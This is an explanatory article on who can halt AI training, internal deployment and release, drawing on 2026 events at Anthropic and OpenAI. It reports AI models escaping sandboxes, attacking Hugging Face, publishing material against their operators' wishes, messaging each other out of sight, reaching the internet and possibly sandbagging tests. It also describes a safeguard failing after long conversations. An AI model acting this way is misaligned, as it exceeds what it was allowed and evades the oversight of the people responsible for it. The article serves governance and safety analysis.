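# Stop authority over AI training and release: who sees the test results, who can block the next stage and who approves exceptions

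## What a stop decision is and who takes part in it

A stop authority is a person or body with the recognised power to prevent or interrupt an AI model's training, its use inside the company that built it, or its release to the public. A stop decision is a single use of that power. The stop may be temporary or permanent, and may apply to all users or only some. AI companies began to publish rules for such decisions in 2023, and governments have since added legal duties. Outsiders easily misread the arrangements because some of the groups that take part in each decision cannot stop anything.

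### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from the American company Anthropic, is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on testing the model, covers what staff saw during training, how the company began using the model internally and why it withheld it from general release.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and developers test snapshots of the model as the run goes on. Early signs suggested that Mythos Preview had very strong general abilities. Staff also found that in about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got past network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut through its task. Stopping at this stage means halting the run. The company loses time and computing power, but it keeps its snapshots and can resume later, lock the weights away,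 or delete them. Almost everything is still reversible, but as the downloads show, a model can reach outside its training environment before anyone has decided to use it.

The next stage was internal deployment, the use of the model by Anthropic's own staff and systems. With earlier models, the company had let staff use a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked good enough. This time it added a 24-hour window before internal deployment, when only a small testing group had access. During that window, specialists in alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend), interpretability (what goes on inside it) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They combined their findings into a single recommendation to proceed, which research leadership reviewed before the company lifted the restriction. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

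The testers had missed the model's worst behavior. Staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed test computer. It did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. Another version posted internal technical work on a public page against the wishes of the employee it was working for. Anthropic later blamed the short testing window, which drew attention to blatant faults, and the difficulty of imitating long working sessions in a test. Staff can cut off a model's internal access, but they may not be able to retract what it has already published. In a separate risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding and generating data, and that kind of work stays in a company's systems after the model is removed.

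In April Anthropic released the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, its published rules on severe risks, did not require this restriction. A stop can therefore come from judgment as well as from a rule, and someone must have the authority to order one when no rule applies.

How much a stop can achieve after release depends on how the model was released. If the company runs the model on computers it controls and customers reach it over the internet, the company can switch it off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after an order from the US government, and restored access on 1 July. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the last useful stop comes before publication. The law and policy site Just Security describes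 a model whose weights are public as "beyond anyone's power to withdraw". The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model this way in January 2025.

Stop authority also matters before release. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a test environment and spent three days attacking Hugging Face, a repository of AI tools. OpenAI did not notice for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, reporting on a talk by OpenAI researchers, adds that agents in separate test environments had been leaving each other messages since May. All of this happened in internal testing, so a body whose authority began at release would have had no decision to make.

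Outsiders also see the least at this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of unsolved questions in the field, finds that companies have become more open about external releases, but their protocols for internal deployment remain largely unknown. It also cites researchers who suspect that many such protocols do not exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a public release draws scrutiny and that companies often fix what users complain about, while internal use produces no such signals. It compares AI companies with drug companies, which must send trial protocols to the US regulator before testing begins. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of the models they use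 internally. The governance information would show who could have blocked that use.

### The roles around a decision

Suppose a company called Tarn Labs has a Frontier Safety Board with seven members. The company's testers find that a new model can break into common office software, and that the safeguard against such requests fails one time in twenty. The board reads the report, questions the testers and votes six to one to recommend waiting a month. The chief executive rejects the recommendation and waives a company rule that requires a second test of the safeguard before launch. The head of products then signs the release. An auditor later reviews the file and finds that everyone followed procedure.

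The board at Tarn did its work well, but it could only receive evidence and give advice. The head of products held the power to approve, and the chief executive granted an exception and overrode a recommendation to stop. Nobody held a veto. An outsider could find this out by asking what would happen to the launch if the board voted no and everyone else carried on as planned, without studying the board's charter or its members' qualifications.

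Real arrangements split the roles in less obvious ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first set of rules for severe risks, is a useful example because it specifies who holds most of them.

| Role | What the holder does | Holder in OpenAI's 2023 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Producing evidence | Tests the model and reports the results | Preparedness team |
| Receiving evidence | Gets the results in time to act on them | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board, through a monthly report |
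| Advising | Recommends a course of action | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approving | Gives the permission that the step needs | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Vetoing | Blocks a step that others want to take | Board, by reversing an approval |
| Granting an exception | Permits a step in advance although it fails a rule | None named in the governance rules |
| Overriding | Sets aside a stop, or a recommendation to stop | Leadership, against the advisory group; board, against leadership |
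| Checking afterwards | Examines the tests or the decision | Outside auditors for the tests; board for the decision |

Leadership could decide without the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of staff from across the company, and OpenAI stated explicitly that the group had no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appointed the group's members and chair, after consulting the board, and the chair had the final word within the group. The directors had more power. They could reverse the chief executive's decision to launch or to stop, and they were to receive the documents without having to ask, but the decision stood unless they acted.

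Government proposals can also require testing without giving the tester power to block release. One proposed US framework would require every frontier developer to submit a model to CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI systems, before releasing it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, notes that CAISI could not block deployment, and that a developer could release the model anyway if the tests ran past a deadline. The test would be mandatory, but the company would decide whether to release the model. Testing may still do good, since a company that released a model despite a bad result would do so knowingly.

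Reviews done after an incident also have limits. After the July incident, OpenAI engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and another research group to assess the agents' behaviour. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that its review would be short and would answer a fixed set of questions, without a full search for root causes. Such a review can improve the next decision, but only on the questions it was asked to answer.

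### Having a switch and having the authority to use it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) draws on a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably. Cullen and Brennan reserve "control" for the capacity to start, limit or end an action. By that definition, the board at Tarn Labs had no control, no matter how closely it watched.

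*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) gives a fuller definition of control as a capacity that identifiable people and institutions actually have. They must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent, interrupt or limit the action while there is still time to change the result. They must also be held accountable if they fail to act when they should. When a decision cannot be reversed, as with publishing a model's weights, control exists only beforehand.

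The same paper separates technical control from institutional control. Technical control means that someone can monitor, restrain or shut down the system. Institutional control means that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that this should be done. Institutional control depends on technical control, but the ability to shut a system down does not give anyone the authority to order it.

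A body can have the authority to order a stop but lack the technical means to carry it out as ordered, or the reverse. In June 2026 the US government used its authority to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied at once, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that OpenAI engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The trouble began with this delay, as nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI lacked the authority to halt its own tests. The company's technical fix also failed. It rebuilt the affected service and wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the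 tests restarting.

From their definition Rosenbacke and colleagues derive three questions, which they want every builder, funder, regulator and user of advanced AI to answer in public:

1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable when the decision is to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they think it wrong?
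3. What follows once AI systems produce new AI systems more quickly than people can examine them?

They require an answer to name a person, give a date and include a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. The answer must also cite a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or state that there has been none. Tarn Labs would fail the first question because its board could only make recommendations.

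The demand for one named person is the most debatable part. It prevents a committee from spreading responsibility so widely that no member is accountable, but the paper concedes that it may also push that person towards whichever choice is easiest to defend later. The paper supports its remedies largely by analogy with older institutions, such as referees and bank supervisors, and does not claim to have shown that they would work for AI. Three of its authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. None of this makes the paper's questions much less useful, because one can put them to a company without accepting the remedies.

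### From company promises to legal duties

Anthropic (2023) introduced the first company framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September of that year. The policy based its structure on the safety levels of biological laboratories, with stricter measures for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for its models' abilities. Staff were to test for dangerous abilities every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. If a model had already reached the next level during training, staff were to lock down its weights immediately, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them.

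The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who made sure the company carried out its commitments. The RSO reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside management that elects some of the directors. The description of the post covered implementation and reporting but did not include a power to block a launch. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the LTBT.

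OpenAI followed with its own framework on 18 December 2023, soon after its board had briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Straits Times reported that the framework further strengthened the board, which could now hold back a model that management considered safe. Under the framework, OpenAI would not deploy a model whose risk, with safeguards in place, was above "medium" on a four-step scale, or develop one further if that risk was above "high". By February 2025, the board also had a Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) described this committee as overseeing major releases and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) as making recommendations to leadership.

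These rules were voluntary, so the company that wrote them could change them. Anthropic's version history (2026) runs from 1.0 to 3.3, with a complete rewrite in February 2026. In April the company clarified that it can pause development whenever it sees fit, even where the policy does not require it. Any company is free to do that, but in the 2023 text Anthropic had made a promise to pause.

Governments have also introduced legal duties. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission starts enforcing them on 2 August 2026, and enforcement can include recalling a model. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act create new reporting duties, according to Charnock and colleagues.

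The matter became urgent in 2026. After the OpenAI incident, the UN panel warned that stopping one such episode gives no assurance about more capable systems. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. In a statement that Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, employees of such companies wrote that society may need the option to gain time, and that the tools for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development do not yet exist.

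## Setting decision points, default outcomes and conditions for restarting

A stop authority can act only at points in a model's training and release where someone has to make a decision. Whoever designs the arrangement chooses those points and sets, for each one, what triggers it, who has to prove what, what happens if the proof is inconclusive, and what would allow work to restart. If a company leaves one of these choices open, its staff have to make it during an incident. That happened at OpenAI in September 2026, when an automatic stop failed and staff became confused about whether the run should have stopped.

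### Which steps need a decision, and what triggers it

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a single AI project under US government control, with a board that decides whether to proceed at four kinds of point. The first is before pre-training, the long opening phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The second is before post-training, which refines the model and adds safety features. The third is before internal deployment, which the board can allow for some purposes and refuse for others. After that, staff need a new decision whenever they want to give the model more access, such as to more data or outside systems.

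OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). These reviews would not have caught the incidents of July and September, because both happened during research. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for research jobs in which a model works as an agent, so some decisions now come within the research stage.

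Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor control three steps: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting agents work outside a sealed test environment. They also point out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which incidents staff class as minor. No board could meet about each one, so it makes more sense to put the decision points just before steps that staff cannot undo or that extend what the model can reach, and to have the board review the earlier, smaller choices at those points.

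People also need a signal that a decision is due. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical staff report at regular intervals, at each set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. Regular reports are useful if a team has stopped looking for problems, because they arrive even when nobody is worried. Among the company frameworks that Hastings-Woodhouse compared, OpenAI's called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for stopping, so that leaders hear of the danger while it is still growing.

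OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed capability limits that all companies would share. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, they would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit.

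Other triggers describe the dangerous ability directly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. This definition is much closer to the feared harm than a compute figure is, but experts have to judge whether test results meet it.

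A promise to stop is hard to enforce if it doesn't specify what would trigger the stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, quotes his assurance that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe it could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if that belief is wrong.

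### Who has to prove what

Suppose a test report arrives at the fictional Tarn Labs on Friday evening, the launch is due on Monday, and nobody on the safety board opens the file. Tarn Labs releases the model on Monday if its rule is "proceed unless someone objects", and holds it if the rule is "hold unless someone approves". The choice of rule matters when evidence is late, missing or ambiguous, which is common with new AI models. It makes little difference when the board has read a clear report in good time.

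The argument for letting work proceed by default is that most training runs and updates turn out to be harmless, and a slow reviewer could block all of them without giving a reason. Reviewers with a long queue may also start to approve by habit, in which case the hold no longer protects anyone. The argument for holding work by default is that the developer knows the model best and can most easily produce evidence about it, while a reviewer who has to prove danger has less information and less time. Altman and Brockman favour putting the burden on developers. Under their proposal, as InfoCom describes it, a company would have to show that it has adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass a set limit. They do not say how this would be enforced.

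Under the hold rule, a project may have to pause because nobody knows how to supply the proof. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's technical teams to present a safety case at every decision point, and would hold the model at its current stage if they cannot, whether because the model is unsafe or because the science is not ready. The precedent is nuclear power, where reactor designers in the United States must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far beyond those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

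A government project without domestic rivals might be able to accept such a rule, but a company that applied it could be stopped indefinitely while its competitors carried on. Anthropic relied on this argument in February 2026 when it withdrew its earlier commitment to pause. In the new text, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That is a reason to doubt that a lone pause helps, but it is a weaker reason to let a particular step go ahead unexamined. A company can wait for approval before publishing a model's weights and still let staff start a closely monitored test that they can end in seconds.

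An approved safety case can also be wrong. OpenAI's case for its September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. If a safety case lists its assumptions, staff can treat the failure of any one of them as a reason to stop.

Evidence is often inconclusive, and the rule then has to specify whether to proceed or wait. In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were launching models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared,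 and Anthropic released it. In hindsight the delay was unnecessary, but Amodei could not have known that when he ordered the tests.

Deadlines also need a default outcome. The proposed US testing scheme would favour release when tests overran, but OpenAI adopted the opposite default for alerts during research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes automated monitors that page the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even without proof that anything is wrong.

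The rule covers reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results) and evaluations when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For a newer model, Astra, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this continues whether or not anyone orders a stop.

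### How likely must the danger be?

Some simple decision theory shows how much doubt should be enough. Let *p* be the probability that a step is dangerous, *L* the loss from wrongly allowing a dangerous step, and *C* the cost of a needless delay. If the company goes ahead, its expected loss is *pL*. If it waits, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the delay is needless only when the step was safe. Waiting is the better choice when

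*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, and so the company should stop when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If wrongly allowing the step would be 99 times as bad as a needless delay, then *L* = 99*C* and the threshold is 1/100, so the company should stop whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If every case came in just above that threshold, about 99 stops in 100 would be needless, and the stop authority would look far too cautious even though each stop was the right decision.

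The algebra is sound, but the estimates it uses are weak. *C* is fairly easy to estimate from lost revenue, idle computers and the time that rivals gain, whereas *L* may involve a catastrophe that has never happened. If one board member thinks *L* is 99 times *C* and another thinks it is 9 times *C*, the first will stop at a 1% risk and the second at 10%, so they will disagree whenever the estimated risk falls between those figures. Much of *L* would also fall on people outside the company, while the company bears most of *C*, so managers who count only the company's losses will set the threshold too high.

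If a competitor would release a similar model anyway, waiting prevents only part of the loss. If it prevents half, *L*/2 replaces *L* in the formula, and the threshold in the example rises from 1% to about 2%. For someone who thinks *L* is very large, the competitor's release would justify going ahead only if waiting prevented almost none of the loss.

Estimating *p* may be harder still. Testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure before they can say, with 95% confidence, that a fault occurs in fewer than 1% of cases, and that result applies only to the conditions they tested. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that models may be able to tell a test from real use and may underperform on purpose. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't correct for that. The people who built the model are often also the ones who estimate *p*. A company can at least agree on *L*, *C* and the resulting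 threshold before seeing the results, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the launch date.

### OpenAI's stops of 2026

OpenAI used several kinds of stop within three months. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, it halted runs of its frontier models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

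On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded overnight that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the default in the company's framework, which is to "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security controls it needs. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not meet its new security requirements. This may still have been consistent with the framework, since OpenAI had found only that it could not exclude the Critical level, and the default requires it to specify safeguards but not to have them all in place. However, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risks of a Critical model during development, whatever the plans for release.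 Eleven days after the announcement, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

In a post of 18 August, OpenAI disclosed two more stops. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them itself to find weaknesses. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI did not give the dates of the pause or specify how much evidence it would need to start the large run.

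The 30-minute rule failed in an early incident. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet. Staff received an alert within 15 minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, but the run did not stop automatically. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. That is five times as long as the rule allowed for an alert that staff could not clear. The default was cautious, but people had relied on an automatic system to carry it out. When the system did not stop the run, they took this as a sign that perhaps no action was needed.

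OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. To lift the pause, it had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more attack testing. Unlike the first condition, the second requires no particular result, and as published it leaves open what should happen if the testers find new problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they did find more weaknesses. OpenAI patched its systems and said in late October that it had resumed training, but without internet access until it judges its safeguards adequate. The halt had lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model that had reached the internet.

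| Stop | What it covered | Who ordered it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Not published | Clearance of each workload in turn |
| 7 August | Astra activities below the new security standard | Not published | Each activity's move to the new standard |
| Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for deployment | Not published | No test published |
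| On hold at 18 August | Largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Not published | More evidence of alignment required; amount not published |
| 20 September | The run in which a model reached the internet | Not published; someone stopped it by hand | Nothing; OpenAI abandoned the model's training |
| 11 days, after 20 September | All other training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Not published | Conditions: a confirmed fix and more attack testing |

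OpenAI's November post adds only that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) "may" review such determinations and that the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may oversee them. Outsiders can therefore tell that OpenAI is able to stop its own work at considerable cost, but not whether any particular person or body could have required it to. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, the press could name the man who ordered the delay.

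### Anthropic's delays and the debt of unfinished reviews

Anthropic's stops of late 2026 were planned. Amodei disclosed in his November essay that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the announcement, adds that Anthropic had paused new general releases of frontier models until it got better at flagging misuse.

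When a newly trained model advances the frontier, Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. Amodei says the wait slows a loop in which each model helps to build the next, and gives people time to study the newest one. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

These arrangements end in different ways. The training delay has a date and requires satisfactory progress, but Anthropic will judge that progress itself and has published no standard for it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day on which training starts, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. There is no reported requirement for staff to reach a finding before the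 14-day wait ends. Under Amodei's proposed law, the agency would have to act to prolong the wait, so the default after 60 or 90 days would be to proceed, even if the checks were unfinished.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for the backlog of checking that builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation of models before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties, incidents and new abilities of the last one. They propose that developers publish two figures for each generation. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance.

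Suppose that Tarn Labs builds a model every 60 days and has a single team that needs 75 days to check each one. The second model waits 15 days for its review to begin, the third waits 30, and the fifth waits 60, by which time the sixth is ready. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, by one measure. Unless checking also speeds up, delays like these will grow.

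Comparing the two figures does not show when to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a good review may take longer than training did, and that a quick one may be excellent. They therefore add a completion rule, under which the developer publishes in advance the tests, open questions and incident reviews that must be finished before the next step. A company could do this alone, but they would prefer an outside supervisor to keep the clocks, because the developer could start the first one late or declare a shallow review complete. Outsiders could also use published figures to judge whether a waiting period is long enough. If independent reviewers needed 75 days for a model, a 14-day wait would be too short. OpenAI needed two months to understand what its agents had been doing before July, which suggests that two weeks may often be too little.

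### Restarting work and practising the stop

OpenAI's July stop shows why companies rarely restart everything at once. Restarting in stages limits the disruption, and small runs can produce the evidence needed for larger ones. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. This makes sense as long as that work has to meet the same requirements as other work, because a model that can break out of a test environment is just as dangerous in a safety experiment.

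Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed procedure for who should authorize halting and resuming a training run. Any member of the technical staff may halt a run at once through a single contact person, whose only task is to carry out the instruction. Senior staff rotate through that post and do not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the employee who ordered the halt sends a written justification to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. If nobody resolves it at a lower level, the board decides whether to extend the halt or resume training. The board needs a safety case from the technical team to resume.

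The threshold formula supports this ladder. Suppose an hour's halt does 1 unit of harm and a wrongly allowed step does 100,000. An hour's halt is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above about 0.001%, and it will easily be above that when a junior employee is honestly alarmed. Six weeks is about 1,000 hours, so if the harm from halting grows in proportion, the threshold for a six-week stop is about 1%. A longer stop needs better evidence, and it is reasonable to ask more senior people to weigh it. The main objection is that a hostile or mistaken employee could keep interrupting the work. Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff request a halt and another team must review the request quickly, but warns that some dangers may develop too fast for that.

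Before work resumes, someone also has to ask whether the repair fixed the cause. Hastings-Woodhouse cautions that hasty attempts to patch a model's bad behaviour can reinforce it, for example by teaching the model to deceive. A model that passes a test it failed last week may have learned only about that test. New tests from people who had no part in the repair would give better evidence. When OpenAI abandoned its September model, it avoided this problem but lost the training already done.

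Staff also need to practise. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drills like those of the US State Department, which rehearses urgent intelligence warnings with the aim of delivering each one in under ten minutes. OpenAI has since built a faster switch. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* describes Control Room, which the company announced on 9 November. Every research job carries an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room before it answers a request from that job. Once a researcher or an automated monitor orders a stop, the job gets no further output, even if its own program keeps running. If Control Room breaks down, the research models answer no requests until it is working again, so the default is "hold unless someone approves".

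OpenAI says the halt takes at most 35 seconds after the order is given. This is the company's own limit for the system, not a result from a published drill. Clubic notes that no independent body has published a verification of the figure, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used the switch. The limit also excludes the time staff take to decide to give the order. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* recalls the two and a half hours that passed in September. A faster switch would have saved most of that time only if staff had known they were supposed to use it. A useful drill would therefore come without warning, preferably at night, and measure how long the people on duty take to decide after the alert.

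## Getting evaluation results to the people who decide

The people who can order a stop have rarely run the tests themselves. They usually get a summary of a report on the test runs, and sometimes only a spoken briefing on that summary. A board with full power to block a launch will not use it if the summary or briefing leaves out the reason to do so.

### How a result changes on its way up

Suppose testers at Tarn Labs send 400 dangerous requests to a new model, and 20 get past the safeguard. The testers made 40 of the requests after a long conversation with the model, and 16 of the 20 failures were among those. The safeguard therefore failed 40% of the time after a long conversation and about 1% of the time otherwise. The testers' report includes both rates, but the summary for executives gives only the overall rate of 5%. The head of safety, who has ten minutes with the board, then tells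 it that the safeguard stops 95% of attacks. Each statement is accurate, but the board doesn't learn that an attacker can often get past the safeguard by holding a long conversation first.

Errors can enter even earlier, when staff turn raw data into findings. In its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic cited a survey about how its staff used the latest model. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small, and the answer options too coarse, to reveal much about risk. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this on other evidence because it judged Anthropic's inadequate. A director who read only Anthropic's conclusion would not have learned how weak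 the support for it was.

The best protection is to let at least one decision-maker, or an adviser who works for them, open the raw results. Directors can't read 400 transcripts, but an adviser could read the 20 failures and a random sample of the rest in a day or two. Access does not settle what the data mean. METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on extensive internal data, but reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Someone who has seen the data can at least tell the board about such doubts, which summaries tend to leave out.

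Colleagues who criticise a draft know its weak points, but their objections can disappear if the writers reword a passage and send up only the new version. It helps to send the criticism along with the report. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when it published a review by two other employees alongside *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether the company's models might secretly work against it. METR received drafts with and without the redactions for its own *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so it could compare what insiders and the public would read.

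Testers should also list what they did not test, because good results alone don't show readers what is missing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes and might more often recognise when somebody is testing them. A test can also stop being informative while still in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score so high that the tests no longer register improvement. A decision-maker who sees only the top score may mistake it for a precise measurement.

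Decision-makers need time to read even a complete report. The August report's section on misalignment alone runs to more than 60 pages, or about three hours at three minutes a page, and readers may then have questions for the testers. A rule that nobody may decide until, say, two working days after delivery would protect that time. The two days should start when all the decision-makers have the same documents. If executives get the report a week before the board does, they can arrive with a settled position and prepared answers to objections that the directors have not yet had time to identify. In an emergency, the rule should delay only a decision to proceed, so that anyone with the authority to stop can still do so at once.

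### Anthropic's route from draft to board

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out how Risk Reports reach the company's decision-makers. Experts on each kind of risk make the assessments and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the experts may revise the draft. Anthropic will usually ask trusted outsiders for comments too. The report, the internal criticism and any outside comments that have arrived go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who decide whether the assessment is adequate and approve any plans that depend on it.

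Once the two executives have approved a report, they must "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board and the LTBT must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

Directors receive the criticism with the report, so they can learn what worried the staff even if the executives were not persuaded. But Anthropic doesn't say how many days "promptly" means or set a minimum reading time, and the directors usually read about a decision the executives have already made. The list of what directors receive also omits the outside comments, which Anthropic may well forward but has not promised to.

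Risk Reports are also too infrequent to include the evidence for every launch. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months and may set the cut-off date for its contents up to 30 days before publication. In between, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. The next Risk Report must discuss whether decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. The full procedure therefore reviews many decisions about internal use weeks or months after staff made them.

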